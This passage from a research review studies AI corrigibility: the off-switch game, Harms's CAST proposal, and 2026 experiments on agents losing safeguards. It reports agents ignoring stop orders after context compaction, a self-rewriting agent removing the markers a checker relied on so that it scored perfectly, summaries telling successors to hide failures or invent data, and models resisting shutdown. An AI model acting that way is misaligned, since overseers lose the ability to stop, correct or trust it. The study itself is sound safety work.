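The robot makes the repair that uses up 1 at 20 per cent but not at 1 per cent. The last column is more worrying, because real people make mistakes. A robot that is fairly unsure will tolerate a person who chooses wrongly a quarter of the time, but one that is nearly certain will bypass anyone who errs more than once in fifty decisions. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. Only the car knows what it is supposed to do, so it would be irresponsible for it to offer the toddler an off switch.

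For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve, they put the gain from waiting as

Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × c

where μ is the robot's average estimate of U and σ² is its variance, a measure of how unsure the robot is. The sensitivity s is how sharply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. As σ² shrinks to zero, so does the first term. At complete certainty, waiting for a perfect judge only ties with doing what the robot had already decided to do, and any upkeep cost breaks the tie. If the judge is imperfect, the robot prefers to have no switch.

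Designers can't solve this by keeping the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthens its motive to wait but makes it worse at its job, especially when it has more actions to choose from. They also note that the person is the robot's only source of information in the game. With another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs there, and then decide for itself. So the robot will maintain the switch only while it still has something to learn from the person and can't learn it more easily another way.

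### Carey's mistaken reward

A robot that stopped caring about its switch because it had correctly learned what people want might do little harm. Ryan Carey's reply, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a system that is confident because of a bug. (In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine tries to serve a person's goal while learning what that goal is.) The system is the one from the earlier games, with a safe job worth 1, a project worth 2 or −50 to people, and a one-in-ten chance of a sign error that turns the −50 into +54.

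The faulty system is uncertain, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, and it treats orders as evidence. But it is unsure only whether the project is worth 2 or 54. An order to stop may change how likely it thinks each value is. Both values are higher than the 1 it would get for the safe job or the 0 for shutting down, so no order can change its decision.

Suppose people always order the safe job, and order a shutdown if the system starts the project anyway.

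| Version of the game | Average result for people |
|---|---|
| No shutdown button | −1.5 |
| A button that the system obeys only if it judges that best | −1.5 |
| A button that the system is hard-wired to obey | 0.9 |

A faulty system is paired with a harmful project in 5 per cent of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so no other orders could bring the average above zero in the first two versions. A button that the system may ignore changes nothing, whereas the hard-wired button stops the faulty system.

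The same error removes the motive for upkeep. The faulty system estimates that pressing the button could never avert a loss, so L is zero and the system won't use any resources to repair the button. An agent that values the button as a source of information may therefore neglect it in the cases where people need it most.

Carey argues that errors like this are quite realistic. A wrong starting probability or a badly chosen discount rate can produce the same result. The theorems about the off switch assume that the system's beliefs about people's goals are correct, given the evidence, but shutdown buttons are for cases where that kind of assumption has failed.

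Carey considers one way a system could test itself for such errors. For a trial period, the system does whatever people tell it to and checks how well its model predicts their orders. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying for good. But suppose the system mistakes two actions, one better than the other, for the same action. It sees people choose that action every time, concludes that it predicts them perfectly, and after the trial always carries out the worse of the two. If the better action was shutting down, it will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

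Carey prefers a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even when the rest of the system contains large mistakes. The system would then need a reason to keep the module, and that reason would also have to survive those mistakes. Compensating the system for shutting down doesn't give it such a reason, as the game with the detour showed.

### Christiano's self-correcting agent

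In the online post *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) proposes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including preferences about the agent itself. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent turns off because the overseer wants it to. It doesn't have to treat the press as evidence about some deeper goal, and it doesn't need carefully balanced payoffs.

The same motive would lead the agent to maintain safety measures. If the shutdown wire corrodes, the overseer would presumably want the agent to repair or report it, so the agent does, even if nobody thought of the wire in advance. The overseer's wishes also limit what the agent gives up for upkeep. It would spend an hour on the wire if the overseer would approve of that, but it would not spend a year.

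Christiano argues that the agent doesn't need an accurate picture of human values for this. A rough model is enough to predict that people want a robot to turn off when they press the button and don't want it to lie to them. He contrasts this with an agent that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it shares with people. A slight difference between its goals and theirs could make them adversaries. He expects this problem in CIRL too, because the agent's model of people will inevitably contain mistakes.

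Christiano's larger claim is that a corrigible agent prefers to build successors that share the *overseer's* preferences, whereas most agents build successors that share their own goals, errors included. The corrigible agent may have the overseer's preferences slightly wrong, but it knows that the overseer would want a better approximation, so each version has a reason to correct the last. Christiano compares most approaches to walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal, and this one to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a slip sends the walker back to the middle.

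This could make a large difference. In the earlier calculation, each redesign had a 5 per cent chance of dropping the shutdown code, so the code had only an 8 per cent chance of surviving fifty redesigns. Now suppose that when the code is missing, the agent still knows that people want it and has a 90 per cent chance of restoring it at each redesign. The code is then present about 95 per cent of the time, whether after five redesigns or fifty.

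This works only for losses that leave the motive intact. An agent that no longer cares what the overseer wants has no reason to restore that concern in its successors. If one redesign in a hundred produces such an agent, the chance of getting through fifty redesigns without one is only 61 per cent. Christiano accepts that some small changes to an agent would take it out of the ravine, and that corrigibility learned from training can't by itself protect against failures of training.

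The agent also inherits its overseer's attitude to maintenance, and people are often careless about equipment they seldom use. An overseer with a deadline may prefer, in the short term, that the agent skip the stop code and finish the cranes. An agent that acts on short-term preferences would then leave out the stop code, though it could point out the risk first if it predicted that the overseer would want to hear about it.

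### Whether corrigibility goes against the grain

Christiano thinks an agent that serves its overseer's preferences is an exception to Omohundro's argument about goal preservation, because the overseer has preferences about whether the agent protects its goals. Omohundro treated such cases as slightly pathological, but Christiano expects them to be typical of powerful AI.

Yudkowsky objects that an exception for human correction won't hold as the agent becomes more capable. He compares the task to training a system on sums until it has grasped the general structure of arithmetic, and then trying to get it to answer 555 to 222 + 222 as a special case. Training may produce that answer on familiar problems, but on unfamiliar ones the system will probably fall back on the general structure that made it good at arithmetic. Similarly, an agent that is good at reaching goals in general has learned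 that interference with its plans or its mind is usually bad for its goals, so letting people interfere would be an exception to what it has learned.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who otherwise has high hopes for corrigibility, considers this perhaps the best argument against it. Even a corrigible agent should take cover from an electromagnetic pulse that could fry its circuits. It would have to learn to protect itself from all damage and alteration except what the right people intend. In 2024, Harms knew of no published experiment demonstrating the pressure against corrigibility, and he thought it was an open question whether that pressure would outweigh the pull that Christiano described.

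The objection is mainly about agents that come to resist correction, but a similar one applies to neglect. An agent learning to be efficient learns to skip steps that don't help with the task, and maintaining a shutdown button is usually one of them.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much people need to understand about corrigibility. Yudkowsky would not rely on it unless its central principle were simple enough for people to write down and check. Otherwise, an AI might behave well while it was less intelligent than people, then draw extreme conclusions from the same principle once it could think further. Christiano doubts that the agent would consult a principle in that way. He expects training to shape how the agent reasons at every step, and thinks there is about a 50–50 chance that people can state a clean concept of corrigibility in advance.

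### Harms's single goal

In *CAST: Corrigibility as Singular Target*, Harms (2024) doubts that corrigibility will reliably emerge from a wish to satisfy people. Imagine an agent that serves human preferences but gives happiness slightly too much weight. If it reveals this flaw, people will correct it, and future people will then be less happy, which the agent mistakenly considers a worse outcome. So it has a reason not to reveal the flaw. Harms proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal.

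Harms defines a corrigible agent as one that treats itself as a possibly flawed tool and tries to give its *principal*, the person or group in charge, the power to fix its flaws and mistakes. Such an agent does useful work because giving it an order is one way the principal corrects its behavior. If it ignored a request for coffee, the principal would have less control over it. An agent that also had a separate goal, such as curing a disease, would have the usual reasons to protect that goal from correction, and Harms fears that those reasons could outweigh its aim of staying correctable.

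An agent with this aim would maintain its shutdown button, because a broken one leaves the principal with less power to correct the agent. Harms illustrates the idea with stories about an imaginary agent, Cora, and its principal, Prince. Cora keeps a journal of its reasoning in English, protects it from damage and makes it easy to search. When Cora's ideas about biology become too complicated for Prince to follow, it warns him that he may lose the ability to correct them. Cora also removes a rusty nail from the garage wall, because a principal with a serious infection couldn't correct anything. When Prince tells it to shut down, it does so without arguing.

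The stories also cover successors, as when Prince tells Cora to copy itself to speed up work on a computer-chip factory. Cora objects at first, because a mistake in a copy could spread, and agrees only after checking that Prince understands the risk. It then tests each copy to make sure the copy is corrigible to Prince. Cora does this without a separate rule about successors, because its goal is defined only in terms of Prince's power, and building agents he can't correct would reduce that power.

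A single goal also somewhat limits upkeep. Endlessly inspecting a button would use up electricity and Prince's attention, both of which he needs to correct other things. An agent that strictly prioritizes its switch has no such reason to stop. But Harms expects Cora to get the balance wrong at times. In one story, it follows Prince around the house so he can watch it for mistakes, until he explains that he needs rest to correct it well. In another, it discovers a cheap treatment for stomach ulcers but doesn't mention it, because it sees no way for Prince to profit and doesn't value the patients' health.

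Cora will also kill a burglar if Prince insists. A purely corrigible agent leaves moral judgement to whoever is in charge, so Harms regards misuse as the proposal's greatest weakness. One reader, who otherwise reviewed the proposal very favourably, worries that it would concentrate too much power.

### The flaws found later

Harms had tried to turn the idea into a formula for the principal's power, which the agent would maximise. The formula picks a set of wishes at random and calculates how good the outcome is on average, by those wishes, if the principal acts on them. It then subtracts how good the outcome is on average, by the same wishes, if the principal acts on what they really want. A principal whose actions make no difference has a power of zero.

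In 2025, Harms reported that an agent maximising this quantity would have a reason to ruin the universe. The problem arises even in a small example. A principal is equally likely to want a house painted red or blue, and asks for one of them. The requested colour is worth 1 to someone who wanted it, the other colour is worth 0, and a burnt-down house is worth −100 to anybody. One painter always uses the requested colour. The other burns the house down if the request matches what the principal really wants, and uses the requested colour if it doesn't.

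| | Obedient painter | Arsonist |
|---|---|---|
| First average: the principal acts on the random wish | 1 | −49.5 |
| Second average: the principal acts on the real wish | 0.5 | −100 |
| Power (first minus second) | 0.5 | 50.5 |

In the first row, the random wish matches the real one half the time, so the arsonist burns half the houses. In the second row, the request is always sincere, so it burns them all. Because the formula subtracts the second average, a disaster there counts in the arsonist's favour. In real life, people usually ask for what they want, so the arsonist would usually burn the house.

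Dropping the second average is the obvious fix, but Harms found that it might lead the agent to gather power for itself whenever the principal's wishes were unclear, because power helps with most things the principal might want. Harms withdrew the formula except as a cautionary example, and remarked that none of the other researchers who had read the work seemed to have noticed the flaw.

The other flaws concern the ravine, which Harms had also relied on. Conversations with another researcher, Jeremy Gillen, persuaded Harms that the picture combines distance in behavior with distance in design. An agent can behave almost like a perfectly corrigible one but might need a completely different architecture to become one. Improving it would then mean replacing most of its mind, and a change that large could easily take it out of the ravine. The restoration rate of nine in ten used above assumes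 that a small fault needs only a small repair, which is reasonable for missing shutdown code but less so for a fault in the agent's motives.

Harms also came to expect that the signs of trouble will disappear before the trouble does. An engineer who hears an engine grinding can adjust parts until the noise stops, but still has to drive the car to find out whether the fault is gone. With a very capable AI, the equivalent test could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Developers who keep removing visible failures may end up with an agent that looks increasingly corrigible but isn't. Harms thinks that developers could use a good theory of how such minds work to figure out what else to check, but that nobody has one yet.

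Harms still considers corrigibility the best target for anyone who builds such an AI, though he thinks it wiser not to build one yet. The formula's failure doesn't refute the argument for a single goal, because the formula never captured what Harms meant by corrigibility. But the proposal now lacks a mathematical statement that could be used in proofs, which utility indifference and the off-switch game both have.

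### What developers ask of their models

Harms complained in 2024 that the leading developers were training for a loose mixture of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty rather than for corrigibility as the goal. Their published guidance still combines oversight with other values. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 generally puts not undermining human oversight above the other values. That priority requires non-interference, but Anthropic also wants Claude to help actively in a limited way, by reporting its own or other AIs' unsafe behaviour without being asked.

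OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. This is closer to Harms's idea of an agent with a principal than to an agent that decides for itself when human control is worth preserving.

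The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, reports a new principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

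Cooperation requires more than non-interference. A model that cooperates with monitoring hands over its log when an engineer asks for it, while a model that only avoids interfering could leave the engineer to search. But a cooperative model could help with every inspection and still not mention that the log stopped recording last week unless someone asked. Actively maintaining safety measures would have to come from a broader value, faithfulness to human intent, roughly as Christiano described. For example, people who ask a model to write software for a crane usually intend that someone can stop the crane, even if they forget to say so.

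## What current AI systems do with safeguards they have no reason to keep

Suppose a coding agent rewrites its own software, and the new version no longer keeps the log that engineers used to check its work. Only some explanations for the missing log would support the argument about indifference.

- *Neglect.* Nothing in the process favoured keeping the log, so it disappeared when something else changed.
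- *Incentive to remove.* The log stood between the agent and a reward, perhaps because it recorded shortcuts, so the agent got rid of it.
- *Selection by an outer process.* A program produced many versions of the agent and kept the ones with the best scores, and a version without the log scored well. The agent itself may not have been aiming at anything.

The result looks the same in every case, so telling the cases apart requires knowing what the agent or the outer process was scored on and whether the score rose when the safeguard disappeared.

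### Instructions lost in a summary

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history approaches that limit, its software usually has a model write a summary, deletes most of the history, and lets the agent continue from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. If the summary omits an instruction, the agent no longer has it.

In February 2026, the open-source assistant OpenClaw lost a safety instruction from Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta. Yue had asked it to suggest emails to delete and to do nothing until told. It had obeyed on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which condenses the agent's earlier context. "It lost my original instruction", Yue wrote in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. Yue then typed several orders to stop, and the agent carried on. The lost instruction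 looks like neglect, but that doesn't explain why the agent also ignored the new orders.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned the incident into an experiment. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The instruction was missing from the compaction summary in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 in which the agent deleted emails.

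The researchers then placed 15 different instructions in conversations of about 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and compared several methods of compaction. On average, the summaries kept 17 per cent of the instructions. Several details suggest that the losses came from neglect. Instructions about the format of an answer also disappeared, although an agent trying to escape supervision would gain nothing by dropping those. Most of the summarising models kept an instruction more often if it came late in the conversation, close to the request for a summary. Retention was also higher in shorter conversations, reaching about 90 per cent in one set of 10,000-token conversations.

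Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran a similar test with workplace rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was in view. After one compaction, they broke it in 30 per cent of runs, compared with 47 per cent of runs in which models took the forbidden action without ever having been given the rule. In the 81 summaries Chen checked, agents broke 40 per cent of the rules that were missing from the summary and none of those that were still there. With one model, Chen also removed the rule from a summary by hand, and the model broke it in 60 per cent of runs. The violations stopped when Chen put the rule back.

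Chen also had three models work from one another's summaries. Agents working from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's summaries broke the rule in 33 to 93 per cent of runs, depending on the agent. DeepSeek's model had never broken a rule it could see, but it often failed to preserve the rule in its summaries, much as an indifferent agent shuts down when someone presses the button but doesn't repair the wire.

The summarisers had to use a little space to keep the rule, since restating a rule takes about 47 tokens. As Chen lowered the word limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent.

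Summaries can also add rules. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) gave two small models office and coding tasks and compared their summaries with a record of what they were allowed to do. The summaries contained false restrictions, which the record didn't support, in 1.2 per cent of cases for one model and 2.4 per cent for the other. They contained false permissions in 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. If the models had been trying to free themselves, we would expect more false permissions than false restrictions.

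The false permissions still matter more for safety. In 18 of the 42 cases that Chu traced, someone had given an approval and then withdrawn it, and the summary omitted the withdrawal. When Chu replaced the false permissions with neutral sentences, runs with unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120, and from 17 to 11 out of 48 in a later set.

Chu also describes reports from OpenAI that, during reinforcement learning, models wrote some summaries instructing the agent's next instance to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15 per cent of one model's summaries and 0.27 per cent of another's, and says that better grading later reduced them. Hiding a failure can earn a reward that admitting it would lose, so an incentive to remove a check is a more likely explanation than neglect.

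Agents can also lose safeguards when they condense their long-term memories. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tested 49 combinations of a memory system and a model. In 48 of them, the condensed memory kept a claim but dropped the limits on how the agent could use it. Storing those limits in a label with each memory prevented the unauthorised actions that had followed.

The best remedies for lost instructions also give the upkeep to a separate part of the software, so they don't require the agent to care whether the instructions survive. Wang and colleagues used a small model only to collect the user's standing instructions and attach them to each summary, which kept more than 90 per cent of them. Asking the main summariser to look out for instructions helped less, and retention stayed below 40 per cent in the hardest setting. Chen had the software copy the rule back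 in after every compaction, and violations fell to zero.

### Safety lost while an agent learns something else

Some agents make more lasting changes to themselves, such as retraining their own model, storing lessons from past work, writing new tools, or reorganising the steps they follow. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured safety before and after such changes and called the decline in safety "misevolution". The table shows two of their results and one from *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) for a computer-using agent.

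| What changed | Measure | Before | After | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, after three rounds of coding work | Refuses to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | Neglect |
| Sequence of steps, after 20 rounds of tuning on coding tests | Refuses to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | Selection by an outer process |
| The model itself, after practice at using a computer | Completes unsafe actions | 39.5% | 55.3% | Neglect |

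In the second row, a search program kept whichever sequence of steps did best on ordinary programming problems. The winning sequence wrote three answers and tended to choose the more detailed one, which for a harmful request could be the more harmful one. The program didn't select for harmful code, but its score didn't count refusals, so it didn't select for keeping them either.

Shao and colleagues also studied models that set themselves coding problems and trained on the solutions. All of them became less safe, even when the problems contained nothing openly harmful. Safety declined gradually over 200 steps in two models that the researchers checked every ten steps. A short course of safety training afterwards raised one model's safety score only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level. Telling the memory-using agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised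 its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent.

One of their cases fits an incentive to remove a safeguard better than indifference to it, because limits on refunds made it harder for a simulated customer-service agent to get good ratings. The agent behaved stably for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It soon began giving other refunds that it shouldn't have.

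This evidence shows what can happen to a desirable feature when a process improves something else. It is only indirect evidence about shutdown buttons, because refusing a harmful request doesn't let people stop, correct or check an agent.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying safety measures by including requirements to ask for authorisation or confirmation. Its agents acted as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar and finances. Each agent could rewrite its instructions, its memory procedures or its tools, and was paired with an otherwise identical agent that couldn't change itself. The agents received feedback on whether they finished their tasks, but never on safety.

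The self-modifying agents failed 43.9 per cent of 720 safety tests, and their twins failed none. That gap is misleading because an automated search had revised the tests to find cases where only the self-modifying agent failed. Across all the versions the search tried, the self-modifying agents failed 32 per cent of the time and their twins 24 per cent. Even those figures may exaggerate the difference, since the search produced every version with the same aim.

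The failures have mixed causes. One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have done so by default. That could easily be neglect. Other agents treated urgency or completeness as a reason not to ask for confirmation. Asking can delay a task, so they had an incentive not to. Das and colleagues don't report how many failures were of each kind.

A monitor that read one model's reasoning for signs of trouble caught about 90 per cent of the harmful outputs when the agent had changed its own instructions or memory, but only 55 per cent when it had changed its tools. A tool can lack a safeguard without any mention of this in the agent's later reasoning. This makes neglect hard to monitor, because the agent may have no plan for a monitor to find.

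Safety doesn't always decline with further training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that kept their safety gains when they were later trained for helpfulness. One suggested explanation is that safety training had left the model close to the most helpful behaviour it could easily reach, so later training did little to change it. Such inertia protects a safeguard as long as no nearby change scores better.

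When people do notice a loss, restoring the missing text may not be enough. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) changed an agent's description of itself from careful to decisive and let it store memories of users who rewarded speed. Its decisiveness score rose from 2 to 7. When Tallam restored the original description but left the memories, the score fell only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. The experiment used only five test tasks. It also had no agent that gathered the same memories under the careful description, so the users' preferences might explain much of the shift. Still, the earlier calculations about redesigns assumed that people could fully repair a loss once they found it, which may not hold for an agent with memory.

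### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The agent can change its tools and procedures but not its underlying language model. An outer program, which the agent can't edit, tests each new version and favours high scorers when choosing which to develop further. Over 80 rounds, the best score on one set of programming tasks rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

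In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in which the model sometimes described the results of tools it hadn't used, including software tests it claimed had passed. The agent's code put markers in its records when it used a tool, and a checking program relied on them to detect invented reports. The researchers told the agent not to change the markers and hid the checking program from it. One version of the agent reduced the false reports and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another removed the markers and scored a perfect 2 without solving the problem.

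The score rose when the safeguard disappeared, so this wasn't neglect. It is less clear whether the agent removed the markers in order to raise its score. It couldn't read the checking program, and in a comment in its new code it described the change as a switch to a more structured format. But the outer program gave this version the highest score, which would make it more likely to be the starting point for others. The safest description is therefore that an outer process selected for the change. Zhang and colleagues add that agents gamed the score more often when they could read the checking program, which suggests that some of those agents did have an incentive to remove the check.

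Every version in the same system's archive can still edit code, because the outer program discards any version that has lost that ability. A similar test for the markers would presumably have preserved them too.

*Ouroboros* (2026) describes another self-rewriting coding agent, whose designers protect its safeguards by rule. The agent may not delete the core of its written constitution, which preserves the operator's authority to shut the agent down, roll it back or replace it. Several models review each change the agent makes to itself. These safeguards can survive even if the agent doesn't value them, but someone has to accept the cost of running the reviews. If the owner chooses the low setting, the system skips its review of the whole code base.

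### Agents that train other models

The theory also covers an agent that builds a successor from scratch, and agents can now do part of that work. *PostTrainBench* (2026) measures how well they can train a basic language model to perform better at a given task. It does not establish whether they would follow safety constraints while doing so. No published experiment seems to test whether an agent that trains a model, or writes another agent, carries over a log, a stop function or a habit of deferring to people.

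Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask an agent to write software to control a crane, without mentioning a stop function, and vary how much extra work the function would take. If the agent included it when it was easy and left it out when it was hard, they could estimate how much extra work the agent would do to include it.

Some properties do pass from model to model without anyone choosing them. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) discusses work on how one model's traits can reach another through training data that doesn't openly express them. It also cites *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment in which researchers trained hidden behaviours into models and found that they survived later safety training. So a successor may inherit faults as well as safeguards by accident.

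According to the survey of multimodal agents, it is an open question whether a self-modifying system can preserve a safety property over many cycles if people have no say in its goals, feedback, updates or actions. Existing experiments can't answer this because most compare an agent before and after a short period of change.

### Whether training can instil a lasting motive

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how models treat their own preferences. They asked whether alignment would have to be reflectively stable before people could safely hand research over to AI. They worried that an agent good at long tasks, which must learn to reconsider a plan that isn't working, might learn to do this so generally that it also reconsidered the commitments that kept it safe.

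Researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion and looked for cycles in their preferences. GPT-4 had far fewer. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked GPT-4 whether it wanted to remove it, it said yes every time, under six different wordings, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not. In another test, the models had to solve equations by a method that wouldn't work. GPT-4 switched methods roughly when it would have chosen to on reflection, but GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern.

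Lucassen and colleagues concluded that both risk factors may grow with capability. They also saw a more hopeful reading of the card test, in which models were becoming more consistent while remaining willing to accept correction. The trend is weak evidence either way because it comes from only two models, both long superseded. Removing a cycle among game cards is also very different from giving up a safeguard. The preferential gaps in Thornley's proposal don't require cycles. Researchers later trained language models to choose shutdown times at random, and the models carried part of that training over to a new kind of choice.

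Since then, the studies of self-modifying agents have mostly measured how an agent behaves after a change, not whether it would approve of the change. Chen's experiment offers some evidence about motives because it included both company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, and norms that models often follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's identity number. After compaction, violations rose by 50 percentage points for the company's rules and by only 6 for the norms. A disposition instilled by training can survive the loss of the written rule, but Shao and colleagues' results suggest that further training can erode it.

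Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how to make such dispositions general. Using older versions of Anthropic's Claude, they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

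*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, since some methods can generalise well even if most don't.

Neither deals with the upkeep of safety measures, but they suggest what to try. A model drilled in repairing broken logs might repair logs but ignore an expired security certificate, while one that had learned why people need to be able to check its work might look after both. Researchers could test this by training a model on one kind of upkeep and measuring how well it does another, preferably after it has also had some ordinary training for other tasks.

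### How far the argument about maximisers carries over

Language models can be better or worse at keeping safeguards than the theorems about indifference predict, because developers don't build them to be the maximisers those theorems describe.

A maximiser that valued a rule at more than 47 tokens would never leave it out of a summary. Many models in Chen's experiment left out rules they were disposed to follow, because they were summarising with the task in mind. Making a model care about a safeguard may therefore not be enough unless that concern also affects how it summarises, tidies or redesigns.

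Models can also preserve a safeguard without a reason to. Wang and colleagues examined coding sessions in which the original request contained a constraint, and found that the agent sometimes restated it while working. Because of these restatements, a compaction method that kept only the last five turns retained 17.5 per cent of the constraints. It retained at most 0.4 per cent when the researchers had inserted an instruction near the start of an unrelated conversation. An indifferent maximiser would have omitted the restatements if they used any resources at all.

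The argument applies more directly to the processes that shape these models. For the search program that tuned the coding agent's steps, the loss L in the upkeep formula was zero, whatever the model was disposed to do. Such a process can give up any amount of safety that it does not score for a tiny improvement in what it does score, even if the model has no goals.

As models get better at long projects, they may behave more like maximisers, comparing the effects of each choice and cutting steps that don't help. The theorems would then apply to the models as well as to the process that shaped them, and the models could deliberately drop safeguards that today's models keep out of habit.
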